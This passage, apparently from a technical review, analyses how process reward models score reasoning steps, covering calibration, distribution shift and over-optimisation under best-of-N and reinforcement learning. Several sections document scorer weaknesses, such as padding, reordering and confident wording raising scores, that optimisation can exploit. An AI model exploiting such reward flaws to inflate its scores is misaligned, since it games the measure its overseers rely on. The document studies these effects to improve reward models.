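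Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have tuned PRMs for best-of-N, where only the final answer counts, and that the models now mostly score the answer. The training target may be enough to explain the result. A model that perfectly predicted the probability of success would give 0 to every wrong final answer and 1 to every right one. Its lowest score, or joint lowest, would fall on the last step in every failed response and in almost no successful one, so the share of responses with their lowest score on the last step would roughly equal the policy's error rate. In the same experiments, a majority vote over the eight responses averaged 66.2% accuracy across seven benchmarks. Individual responses were therefore probably wrong at least a third of the time, and a figure a little above 40% is not far from what a perfect model would produce.

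The training data fit this explanation for three of the four PRMs, and the paper gives no training details for the fourth, Skywork-PRM-7B. Math-Shepherd's labels come from rollouts, and the EurusPRM models get their step scores from labels on finished responses, using the implicit-reward method of Yuan and colleagues. For the Qwen PRMs, the team kept a training solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This filtering moves the target towards the correctness of each step, and there is no special reason for that to be lowest at the end.

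*VisualPRM* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how hard labels can put the whole fall on the last step. The task is to find the date in a scanned letter, and the solution has five steps. Sixteen completions sampled after each step gave success rates of 0.06, 0.19, 0.13, 0.56 and 0. The fourth step finds "11/20" in the text and reads it as November 20. The fifth gives 11/20 as the final answer, and no completion sampled after it counted as correct. The hard labels are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0. A scorer that had learned these labels perfectly would give level scores for four steps and then drop to 0, although the measured success rate rose from 0.06 to 0.56 over those four steps.

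Jia and colleagues accidentally produced an extreme case when they trained a PRM on final-answer labels alone, using the worst prefix score as the score for the whole chain. The model soon gave the same uninformative value to every prefix except the last. The last prefix contains the entire solution, so the model could fit the labels without learning anything about the earlier prefixes.

Wang and colleagues also measured how often the policy itself makes mistakes. Their VisualProcessBench contains 2,866 solutions to problems with images, written by four large models. Human annotators labelled all 26,950 steps and marked 7,691 of them (29%) as incorrect. The error rate is low in the first three steps, then rises with step number until it drops sharply from step 15. The team attribute the rise to harder problems needing more steps, and the late drop to chance, because few solutions are that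 long. In most responses, their own PRM gives a step near the beginning a score close to 1. Scores that start high and then fall would at least move in the direction expected from the rising error rate.

At high step numbers, TDRM's scores fall sharply, while VisualProcessBench's error rate improves. These results don't contradict each other, because the problems and policies differ, but the opposite trends are a reason to put little weight on either curve at steps that few chains reach.

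### Averages over chains of different lengths

The average score at step 20 includes only chains with at least 20 steps, and those tend to come from harder problems. The average can therefore fall from one step to the next even if no chain's score does, because the set of chains being averaged changes.

Let $T$ be the number of steps in a chain, and let $\bar s_t$ be the average score at step $t$ over all chains that reach it. The change in the average has two parts:

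$$\bar s_{t+1} - \bar s_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[s(h_{t+1}) - s(h_t) \mid T \ge t+1\right]}_{\text{change within the remaining chains}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[s(h_t) \mid T \ge t+1\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[s(h_t) \mid T \ge t\right]}_{\text{change in which chains remain}}.$$

Suppose a sample contains 100 chains on easy problems, which take five steps and succeed 90% of the time, and 100 on hard problems, which take twenty steps and succeed 30% of the time. A scorer that predicts the probability of success perfectly would average 0.9 on the easy chains and 0.3 on the hard ones at every step. The combined average would be 0.6 up to step 5 and 0.3 from step 6 onwards, only because the easy chains have ended and left the sample.

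A researcher can remove this effect by fixing the problem set, comparing step 5 with step 20 only on problems whose chains reach both. That is enough if all chains for a given problem have similar lengths, but often they do not. On a single problem, half the chains might find a short route, finish in five steps and succeed 90% of the time, while the other half run into difficulty, take twenty steps and succeed 30% of the time. The average over unfinished chains again falls from 0.6 to 0.3 once the short chains finish, this time within one problem.

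Following only the long chains from the start doesn't solve the problem either, because selecting chains by length also selects those that ran into difficulty. Their scores start at 0.6, like all the others, and fall to 0.3 once the difficulty appears. A better method is to keep every chain in the average and carry its last score forward after it finishes. In this example, 90% of the short chains then contribute a 1 and the rest a 0, so the short chains average 0.9. With the long chains at 0.3, the overall average stays at 0.6.

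Another remedy is to count steps back from the end, as Cinquin and colleagues do in their correlation measurements. Every chain with at least five steps contributes to each of the last five positions, so the mix of easy and hard problems stays the same across them. In the sample of 200 chains, the average would be 0.6 at all five. But this count depends on when the chain ends, and the scorer didn't have that information. If chains that are about to finish succeed more often than their text so far suggests, even a perfect scorer's average will move a little.

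The composition problem bears on the TDRM curves, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that the curves' shape may reflect the dataset. Splitting the chains by final answer doesn't remove the problem, since the longest wrong chains probably still come from the hardest questions. The Qwen team's final-step result doesn't have this problem, because each response is compared only with itself.

### The argument from accumulating errors

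The argument that accumulating errors make scores fall has three premises:

1. Every step has some chance of being wrong.
2. Once a chain contains an error, the error persists.
3. The scorer notices the error and lowers its score.

If all three hold, a longer prefix is more likely to contain an error, and so it will tend to have a lower score.

The first premise is safe, but the error rate at a given step number is hard to interpret. In one VisualProcessBench solution, the task is to arrange the digits 2, 3, 4 and 5 into two numbers with the largest possible sum. The solution uses 54 and 32, although 53 and 42 would give a larger sum. The labellers marked that choice as incorrect, the sum 54 + 32 = 86 as correct, and the final answer of 86 as incorrect. The final answer is wrong because of the earlier choice of numbers. The error rate can therefore rise because more steps inherit earlier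 errors, even if new errors become no more common.

Jia and colleagues build the second premise into their prefix labels and limit their main analysis to reasoning without self-correction. The premise is true by definition if the target is whether any error has occurred, but it fails if the target is whether the chain can still succeed.

Models do sometimes recover. Wang and colleagues labelled every step of their solutions for this reason, and they show one in which the model gives a wrong answer and then corrects it. PRM800K cannot record such repairs in most of its data, since its labelling usually ended at the first mistake. For each step, the scorer in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* estimates a break probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step introduces an error into sound reasoning, and a repair probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it fixes an existing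 one. The probability $g_t$ that the chain contains no unresolved error is then

$$g_t = g_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-g_{t-1})\,\beta_t, \qquad g_0 = 1.$$

The table below applies this formula to a 20-step chain with invented rates. Each step breaks sound reasoning with probability 0.05 and repairs faulty reasoning with probability 0.05, and the answer is correct if no error remains at the end.

| Steps written | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
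|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of chains that have never had an error | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
| Share with no unresolved error | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Mean success probability | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Repairs rescue about 20% of chains. With repairs, the score from a scorer that tracks unresolved errors falls by 0.44 instead of 0.64. It still falls because it starts at 1.

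How often real chains recover is less clear. When Li and Li ran rollouts after wrong steps, generally fewer than 15% succeeded, so their model usually failed to recover. Models that check their own work may do better. ProcessBench, a benchmark of 3,400 human-labelled solutions, contains 521 that reach the right answer despite an error. In the Qwen team's own checks of responses with right answers, flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. These cases are evidence against the claim that an error always leads to a wrong answer. They don't measure how often models repair errors, because they include errors that never affected the answer and errors that produced the right one by luck.

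The third premise is the weakest for many current PRMs. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, then tested whether scorers could identify the bad steps. ReasonEval-7B classified 95.5% of the correct steps accurately but only 21.2% of the wrong ones. For RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B the figures were 95.0% and 13.0%. Skywork-PRM-7B showed the opposite pattern, with 30.1% and 79.7%. Volunteers who checked a tenth of the data approved just over 92% of the changes, so some of the inserted errors may be faulty, but far too few to explain these results.

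Errors in solutions that reach the right answer are especially easy to miss. Zhang and colleagues examined 259 such solutions from the hardest part of ProcessBench. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B located the error in 14.7% of them, and their own 72-billion-parameter PRM located it in 64.5%.

A scorer that misses most errors can still produce a curve that looks like error accumulation. Suppose ReasonEval-7B flagged steps at the same rates as on PRMBench, in chains where 5% of steps are wrong. In every 1,000 steps it would flag about 43 correct steps and 11 wrong ones, so four out of five flags would be false alarms. If flags on different steps were independent, 33% of 20-step chains would have no flags, compared with the 36% that have no errors. A score that dropped at the first flag would follow almost the same average curve as one that perfectly tracked whether every step so far was correct, but mostly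 because of false alarms. A fall in the average score that matches a plausible error rate is therefore weak evidence that the scorer is detecting errors.

### Early and late errors

PRMs also differ in which errors they catch. Song and colleagues found that several PRMs, including Math-Shepherd-7B and ReasonEval-7B, detect errors better the later they occur in the chain. Proprietary language models prompted to act as judges did about equally well at all positions.

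Part of the PRMs' improvement could come from the mix of errors, another version of the composition problem. In PRMBench, circular reasoning first appears at step 4.9 on average, and overconfident false claims at step 11.4. Open-source PRMs average 52.9 on the benchmark's overall score for circular reasoning and 64.2 for overconfident claims, so they should look better at late positions even if position itself has no effect. The proprietary judges also score higher on overconfident claims (70.7 against 62.0), but their accuracy does not rise with position, so the mix is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

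Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, ran a more controlled comparison on the same benchmark. They trained two scorers with the same architecture but different labels. They trained one to predict whether each step is correct, using judgments by the language model DeepSeek-V3 as labels. They trained the other, a value model, to predict how likely the steps so far are to lead to a right answer. The step-correctness model was better at detecting early errors, and the value model late ones. A third model with both outputs did better than either at all stages.

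The repair example shows why this should happen. With $n$ steps left, the success probability is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.9^n$ for a chain with no unresolved error and $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.9^n$ for one that has an error, so the gap between them is $0.9^n$. With 18 steps left, an error lowers the success probability from 0.575 to 0.425, a difference of 0.15 that a noisy scorer could easily miss. With two steps left, the same error lowers it from 0.905 to 0.095. Even a perfect value model's score falls only slightly after an early error, because there is time to repair the error and a clean chain could still go wrong. The number of remaining steps is irrelevant to a scorer of step correctness, because an arithmetic slip on line 2 is as wrong as one on line 18.

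The gap also grows when errors are never repaired. If 5% of steps go wrong and every error is fatal, an error with 18 steps left lowers the probability of success from 0.40 to 0, while an error with two steps left lowers it from 0.90 to 0. Early errors cause a smaller drop here only because a chain with many steps left was already likely to fail.

This explains the value model's strength at late positions better than its weakness overall. PRMBench tests the detection of errors, some of which have little to do with the outcome. About a quarter of its cases contain redundant or circular steps, and Song and colleagues note that redundancy does not affect correctness. A value model should keep its score high after a harmless repetition, but doing so lowers its PRMBench result.

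Outcomes also become easier for any scorer to predict towards the end of a chain, because fewer steps remain to be written and the answer eventually appears. Prediction accuracy can therefore rise along the chain without the scorer getting any better at reading mathematics. A rise in accuracy alone does not determine whether the average score goes up or down.

Late detection can still contribute to a falling average. If a PRM misses an early error and detects only its later consequences, the faulty chain's score starts too high and then falls. That fall reflects a change in the scorer's bias rather than a new error. The effect on the average over all chains also depends on the rate of false alarms at each position, which neither PRMBench nor Chen and colleagues' comparison reports.

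### Errors the scorer already expects

The average score does not have to fall, even if every step can fail, every error is fatal and the scorer detects every error. A calibrated success probability, one that matches observed success rates, already accounts for the errors the policy is likely to make. By the martingale result, its average stays level, as it did at 0.36 in the previous section's 20-step example.

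The average score moves when the actual error rate differs from the rate assumed in the scoring. The next table uses the policy from that example, which goes wrong on 5% of steps, and varies the assumed rate. The score is 0 once an error has occurred. Before that, it is the probability of finishing without an error, calculated from the assumed rate.

| Error rate the scorer expects | Mean score at start | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
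|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 8% | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

The policy makes the same errors in all three rows. The average score falls when the scorer overestimates the chance of success, stays level when the scorer is right, and rises when it underestimates that chance. Error accumulation alone therefore cannot lower the average of a calibrated success probability.

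Accumulating errors lower the average of a correct-so-far score. They also lower the average of a score meant to predict success if the scorer underestimates how often the policy will make errors, as it might after training on chains from a stronger policy. The scorer needs recalibrating in the second case but may be working correctly in the first.

### A test that would isolate the cause

Rollouts from successive prefixes of unselected chains would show how much of a fall comes from the scorer. The procedure is as follows.

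1. Fix a set of problems and sample chains from the policy, with no search and no filtering by score, length or outcome.
2. Cut each chain after every step, and have the same policy complete it many times with the same sampling settings.
3. Average the measured success rates at each step number, and carry the final outcome forward for chains that have finished.
4. Average the scorer's output on the same prefixes in the same way.

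The measured success rate should stay level apart from sampling noise. If it drifts, something in the set-up is wrong, such as a completer that differs from the policy. If the success rate stays level while the average score falls, the fall comes from the scorer's target or its bias. The policy may still be making many errors, but they haven't lowered the average chance of success.

To find out whether unforeseen errors are responsible, the researcher also needs to know where each chain first goes wrong, from human labels or a reliable judge. The researcher can then split the change in score between clean steps and steps that introduce the first error. For the scorer in the table that expects a 2% error rate, a clean first step raises the score by 0.014 and a wrong one lowers it by 0.67. Weighted by how often each happens, these changes are a gain of 0.013 and a loss of 0.033, so the score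 falls by about 0.02 on average, and all of that fall happens at the errors. A scorer that marks down longer text, or often flags correct steps as wrong, would also lower the score at clean steps. If a success score falls on average at clean steps while the measured success rate there goes up, error accumulation does not explain that part of the fall.

With 400 chains of 20 steps and 16 rollouts per prefix, the test needs 128,000 completions, many of them short. Developers of PRMs already sample far more than that to make training labels. For their training set, VisualPRM400K, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 completions after each of about two million steps, or about 32 million in total. They turned the success rates into hard labels, but the original rates, averaged along whole chains, would supply the measured half of the test.

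In that dataset, solutions with more than 12 steps had neighbouring steps merged, so their step numbers don't match the original text. The solutions also came from several models in the InternVL2.5 family, and the result would be clean only for chains that the same model both wrote and completed.

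## Distribution shift: scoring text unlike the training data

A scorer can match success rates closely on its training chains and still misjudge other text. Distribution shift is a difference between the text a scorer learned from and the text it has to score. It can come from unfinished text, a new policy, harder problems, or chains that are longer or worded differently. A shift can change both the bias and the noise defined earlier. But on unselected chains, the average score drifts only if the bias changes from one step to the next, so a scorer can be badly wrong about unfamiliar text without any drift.

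### Unfinished text

Many reward models learn from pairs of finished responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that a person or another model preferred. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

$$-\log \sigma\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the gap between their scores into a predicted probability that $y_w$ wins.

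Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that this loss doesn't constrain the scores of prefixes. The loss contains only the scores of finished responses, so if a reward model minimises it, the model will still minimise it after any prefix's score is changed to any other number. If a finished four-step chain scores 2, its running scores could be 5, 4, 3, 2; 0, 0, 0, 2; or −1, 0, 1, 2. The loss is the same for all three, so it doesn't determine the direction of drift.

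The all-zero pattern is an example from Rashid and colleagues, who study methods that guide a language model by adding a multiple of the reward score to each candidate token's log-probability. If every prefix scores zero, the addition changes nothing until the last token, so the language model writes almost the whole response unguided.

A trained network has less freedom than the theorem allows because the same weights score both prefixes and finished responses. Training on finished responses therefore affects prefix scores, but not in a controlled way. The theorem doesn't apply to PRMs, or to ORMs that learn to predict the outcome at every token.

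Ordinary reward models typically have near-chance accuracy on half-finished responses, as Nikulkov found with an 8-billion-parameter model. Across seven of them, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, accuracy was 83.9% to 93.5% on finished pairs and 48.0% to 60.1% on first halves. The two largest both scored 60.1% on first halves, so size helped a little.

The scores were also very unstable. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the root-mean-square change from one token to the next was about 2.1 points. For two finished responses, a gap of that size would correspond to a predicted 89% chance that the higher-scoring one is preferred.

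These results are strong evidence of noise but little evidence for or against drift. If a reward model subtracted two points from every half-finished response, its accuracy on pairs of them would not change. The responses also came from a general preference dataset, where the halfway point often falls in the middle of a sentence. Step-by-step scoring usually cuts the text at more natural places.

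Where a response is cut seems to matter a good deal. In *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) end a segment where the entropy of the language model's next-token distribution is high, meaning that many tokens are plausible. They recommend an entropy threshold that divides each response into five to ten segments. They then scored prefixes made of whole segments with an ordinary reward model trained on finished responses. It picked the preferred response from these prefixes almost as accurately as from full responses. The prefix scores also correlated more strongly with the final scores than they did with fixed-length segments.

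The two sets of results are compatible if a reward model can accurately score a complete thought but not a fragment. Reasoning steps are usually complete thoughts, so the results on whole segments are the better guide to them. But a long prefix shares most of its text with the full response, so some of the correlation between their scores is automatic.

Scores can also drift strongly with depth even when the correlation is high, because adding a fixed amount to every score at a given depth leaves the correlation at that depth unchanged. Li and colleagues found that longer prefixes scored higher on average, which is the one clear measurement of direction for this kind of shift. Their method samples segments until one scores well enough, and they raise the required score steadily along the response to allow for the rise. One plausible reason for the rise is that a reward model trained on finished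 answers scores a prefix as a short, incomplete answer.

### A different policy

Training on prefixes solves the first problem, and Rashid and colleagues propose giving each prefix the label of the full response it came from. A prefix's score then depends on which continuations appear in the training data. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows this with three comparisons. The best response is preferred to a second response, which is preferred to each of two poor ones. The best response and the two poor ones share an opening, which therefore wins one comparison and loses two, so it scores lower than the opening of the second-best response.

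Scores learned from rollouts depend on the completer in the same way. In another of their examples, one prefix leads to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always leads to 4. The rollout values are 0 and 4, so the prefix that can lead to the best response gets the lower score. As shown earlier, such scores drift down when a policy weaker than the completer writes the chain, and up when a stronger one does.

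Rashid and colleagues conclude that prefix scores should not depend on the policy, and train a model to score each prefix by its best possible completion. This scoring makes sense for a search that can find the best completion. Scores still drift under ordinary sampling, because the best available outcome, like viability, cannot be regained once lost. In the example, the first prefix would score 6, and the average score after the next step under the original policy would be 0.

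A new policy can also change how often steps are wrong. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) report in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, although only 14.2% of the full solutions are. They argue that training on such imbalanced labels leads PRMs to score plausible but wrong steps too highly. On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accurately classified 95.4% of correct steps but only 30.7% of wrong ones. For ThinkPRM-7B, the figures were 83.3% and 50.9%.

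A scorer trained on imbalanced labels can still be calibrated, because cross-entropy loss is smallest when scores match the true frequencies, even if most steps are correct. It becomes miscalibrated when the frequency of correct steps changes. Suppose a PRM is calibrated on data where 73.1% of steps are correct, and it gives a certain kind of step 0.75. A new policy gets only 40% of its steps right, but its correct steps look like the old correct steps and its wrong steps look like the old wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, the right score for that kind of step is now 0.42.

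Overcredit lowers later scores only when the PRM detects an error late, as described earlier. Otherwise, the score stays too high. Not all PRMs overcredit steps. GenPRM-7B correctly classified 73.9% of wrong steps but only 52.3% of correct ones, so it would mark down many sound chains.

*Know What You Don't Know* gives the most direct evidence on changes of policy. It compares the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B with measured success rates for six policies. Each policy wrote eight chains per question and completed every prefix eight times. The questions came from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a much harder American school competition. The calibration error in the table is the gap between the average score and the average success rate within each bin of similarly scored prefixes, averaged over the bins. The two R1 models were trained on the output of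 DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length.

| Policy | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 calibration error | AIME accuracy | AIME calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 0.4% | 0.236 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 2.7% | 0.284 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 9.3% | 0.401 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 8.9% | 0.355 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 7.8% | 0.476 |
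| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 14.1% | 0.508 |

Overestimation accounts for 71% to 92% of this squared error on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME. On MATH500 the error is largest for the weakest policies, as one would expect from a PRM that has no information about which policy will finish the chain.

The same experiments give indirect evidence that scores fall along the chain. One uses the PRM's score for the question alone to choose how many solutions to sample for a 99% chance of at least one success. A single sample is enough only if the score is 0.99 or higher. The original PRM called for an average of 1.04 samples per MATH500 question, so its average score before the first step must have been at least 0.98. This starting score was the same for all six policies, whose accuracies ranged from 22.6% to 79.9%.

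The average score can't differ from the average success rate by more than the calibration error, which limits how high the later scores can have been. If the average success rate over prefixes is close to the policy's accuracy, the average score over all prefixes for Llama-3.2-1B was at most about 0.51 (0.226 plus 0.279). So the average score fell by nearly half somewhere after the question. For Qwen-2.5-7B the limit is about 0.90, and the fall may have been small.

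This pattern is consistent with early optimism followed by correction, but a change of policy may not be its main cause. This PRM was trained on filtered labels, which move its target towards the correctness of each step. Even a perfect score for whether the solution is correct so far starts at 1 and falls further for weaker policies. The PRM may also not have been trained on questions without any solution steps, in which case the whole fall could happen at the first step. Anyone who treats the score as a chance of success will overestimate that chance, but it is unclear how much of the error comes from the target and how much from the distribution shift.

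### Harder and unfamiliar problems

A PRM can overestimate success on hard problems because the early steps look much like those on easy ones. The policy may define the variables and write down the first equation correctly even when it can't solve the rest. If most training chains with such openings succeeded, a high score was accurate for them but will be too high on problems where chains with similar openings usually fail.

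For five of the six policies in the table, the calibration error is larger on AIME than on MATH500, and for the R1 models it is about four times as large. The PRM does give lower scores on harder problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score over all prefixes must have dropped from at least 0.70 on MATH500 to at most about 0.44 on AIME. But the policy's accuracy dropped by 71 percentage points, so the scores probably fell by much less than they should have.

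The original PRM's scores for the bare questions barely reflected the difference. They led to an average of 1.25 samples, which implies an average score of at least 0.96, although the best of the six policies solves these problems only 14.1% of the time. With Qwen-2.5-7B, the average score over all prefixes was less than half as high.

*Know What You Don't Know* describes the overestimation as worse for weaker policies, but on AIME the order is nearly reversed. The error is smallest for Llama-3.2-1B, which solves almost nothing, and largest for R1-Qwen-7B, the most accurate. Perhaps the PRM scores the weakest model's attempts low because they are obviously bad, while a stronger model's failed attempts look competent. The R1 models also write in a different style from the ordinary chains in most PRM training sets, so the larger errors on their output could come from style as much as difficulty.

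The size of the error also varies between scorers. ReasonEval-7B was already fairly well calibrated in the same experiments, while Math-Shepherd's PRM overestimated much as Qwen's did. Despite its better calibration, ReasonEval was worse at choosing solutions. Using it to pick from 64 solutions by R1-Qwen-7B to each MATH500 problem lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 62.8%, whereas using the Qwen PRM raised it to 86.4%. Overestimating all the candidates for a problem by the same amount doesn't change their ranking. Cinquin and colleagues also found that PRMs generalise poorly to unfamiliar problems.

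### Longer chains and different wording

Experiments on wording have an advantage over those on policies and problems because the researcher can change the text while keeping the reasoning the same. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, lengthened the steps of existing maths solutions by writing a step twice or by having a DeepSeek language model reword it at greater length. The PRM generally gave the longer versions higher scores, although they contained no new reasoning.

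This bias affects which solutions a PRM selects. Zheng and colleagues gave PRMs eight original solutions and eight lengthened copies for each problem. They compared a PRM trained on PRM800K with a version trained to ignore length. On MATH500 solutions by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the second version chose solutions that were 44% shorter on average, and accuracy rose from 44.8% to 49.2%. The lengthened copies make the problem more severe than it would be among ordinary samples, so the experiment is better evidence that the bias exists than of how much harm it usually does.

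A bias towards long steps raises scores along a chain if the steps get longer and lowers them if the steps get shorter. If every step has the same length, the bias adds the same amount to each score, so adding steps causes no drift. If each extra token added 0.001 to the score, moving from a 60-token step to a 15-token final answer would lower the score by 0.045. Short closing lines could therefore contribute to a drop at the end of a chain, but no one seems to have measured how much.

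In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 chains, some with planted errors. They changed each chain in three ways that should not affect its correctness. They added steps that restate or recheck earlier ones, rather than lengthening existing steps, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or inserted phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The table gives the share of chains whose score rose by more than 10% of its original value.

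| PRM | Padding | Reordering | Confident wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 22.4% | 32.8% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 47.6% | 21.5% | 13.9% |
| Skywork | 11.8% | 30.2% | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek | 38.8% | 15.1% | 8.1% |
| RLHFlow | 1.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Padding had the largest effect on the Qwen and DeepSeek PRMs, and reordering on Math-Shepherd and Skywork. The RLHFlow model looks robust, but its scores were only weakly correlated with correctness (0.10) to begin with. For Math-Shepherd, padding cut the correlation from 0.381 to 0.253 and reordering cut it to 0.229, while random filler text made almost no difference.

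The table counts only increases, so it can't give the average direction. For Math-Shepherd, Shihab and colleagues also report the average change in score: −0.027 for padding, +0.021 for reordering and −0.003 for confident wording. Padding therefore raised the score of more than a fifth of the chains by over 10% and still lowered the average. For a PRM that averages its step scores, they show that adding $m$ steps to a chain of $k$ steps changes the score by

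$$\frac{m}{k+m}\left(\bar r_{\text{new}} - \bar r\right),$$

where $\bar r_{\text{new}}$ is the average score of the added steps and $\bar r$ is the average of the original ones. If padding made up a third of the lengthened chain, a change of −0.027 would mean that the added steps scored about 0.08 below the others.

Either of two biases could produce that result. The PRM may give low scores to repetition, or it may give slightly lower scores to any later step. Only the second would cause a general decline along ordinary chains. The reordering test can't show which bias is present. If a PRM subtracted 0.01 for each position further down the chain, shuffling the steps would leave the average unchanged, because the same positions would still be filled.

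Three annotators checked a sample of 500 altered chains and found that 11.3% of the reorderings had broken the reasoning. Only about 6% of the original 5,000 chains were dropped before the final analysis, so some broken ones probably remained. They could explain part of the loss of correlation with correctness, but they are unlikely to have raised the scores.

### When a shift makes scores fall

Distribution shift lowers the average score along a chain only if the bias falls from step to step, as when a positive bias shrinks. In the next table, the policy succeeds on 30% of its chains, so its average success probability is 0.30 at every depth.

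| Bias along the chain | Mean score at start | Halfway | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant overestimate | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Early optimism, later corrected | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Early pessimism, later corrected | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Growing overestimate | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 |

PRMs probably show early optimism on hard problems, because the first steps contain few signs that the solution will fail and the final answer contains many more. The scores for bare questions fit this pattern. The rising scores in Cascade Reward Sampling look more like early pessimism, but that reward model estimates human preference, and no one compared its prefix scores with a measured success rate.

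The test from the previous section, which compares scores with rollout success at each depth on unselected chains, can also isolate the effect of a shift. Let $B_t$ be the average score minus the measured success rate after $t$ steps. The researcher computes $B_t$ on chains like the training data and on chains that differ in a single respect, such as harder problems or a new policy. If $B_t$ falls more steeply on the second set, the shift has added to the decline. If the shift is a change of wording, the policy also has to complete the reworded prefixes, because the new wording may affect how it continues.

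$B_t$ would fall even for a perfect correct-so-far scorer, so human labels of whether each prefix is error-free should replace the rollouts.

*Know What You Don't Know* provides much of the data for such a test in a public dataset of questions, prefixes and measured success rates. Eight chains for each of 500 questions make 4,000 chains per policy, enough to reduce the rollout error in an average at one depth to about 0.003. The published errors pool prefixes of all lengths, so they show that the PRM overestimates success rates but not where along the chain the overestimate shrinks. Grouping the same prefixes by step number would show that.

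## Over-optimisation of an imperfect reward

Selecting text by its score can itself cause a distribution shift. A search or training run that selects for high scores also selects text that the scorer overrates, and stronger selection brings more of this text into the output. Over-optimisation begins when this harm outweighs the benefit of selection. The proxy reward (the imperfect score being maximised) then keeps rising while the gold reward (the better measure of quality it stands in for) falls.

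### A rare flaw under strong selection

Suppose a policy answers 60% of questions correctly, and a scorer gives 0.9 to right answers and 0.1 to ordinary wrong ones. One response in 1,000 has an odd layout, and these responses are always wrong but score 0.99. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring of N samples, so its accuracy is $0.999^N - 0.399^N$, the chance that no sample has the odd layout minus the chance that every sample is an ordinary wrong answer.

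| N | Mean score of the selected response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 8 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 0.37 |

The policy and the scorer are the same in every row, and only the strength of selection changes. At N = 1 the flaw is ordinary scorer error, and it hardly matters because it affects only 0.1% of responses. If a new policy used the odd layout in 1% of its responses, accuracy at N = 8 would fall from 0.99 to 0.92, but this would be a distribution shift at fixed selection pressure. Over-optimisation is the decline from N = 8 to N = 1,000, which stronger selection alone causes. To detect it, researchers have to measure the gold reward at several selection strengths.

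### The scaling laws of 2022

Collecting enough human judgements to measure over-optimisation is too expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

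They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The KL divergence of the optimised policy $\pi$ from the original policy $\pi_0$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right].$$

If the new policy is ten times as likely as the old one to write each response it produces, the divergence is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. For best-of-N it follows from $N$ alone. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Ordinary sampling spreads $u$ evenly between 0 and 1, while the best of $N$ samples has the density $N u^{N-1}$. The average logarithm of that density is

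$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}N} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

With the distance $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the gain in gold reward followed one curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d).$$

The coefficient $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ sets how quickly they erode. Both differ between the two methods and vary with the size of the proxy, except that under reinforcement learning a single value of $a$ fitted every proxy size. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the reinforcement learning curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. The formula for the reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it probably fails near that point.

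With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.2$, best-of-N peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples.

| N | KL | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

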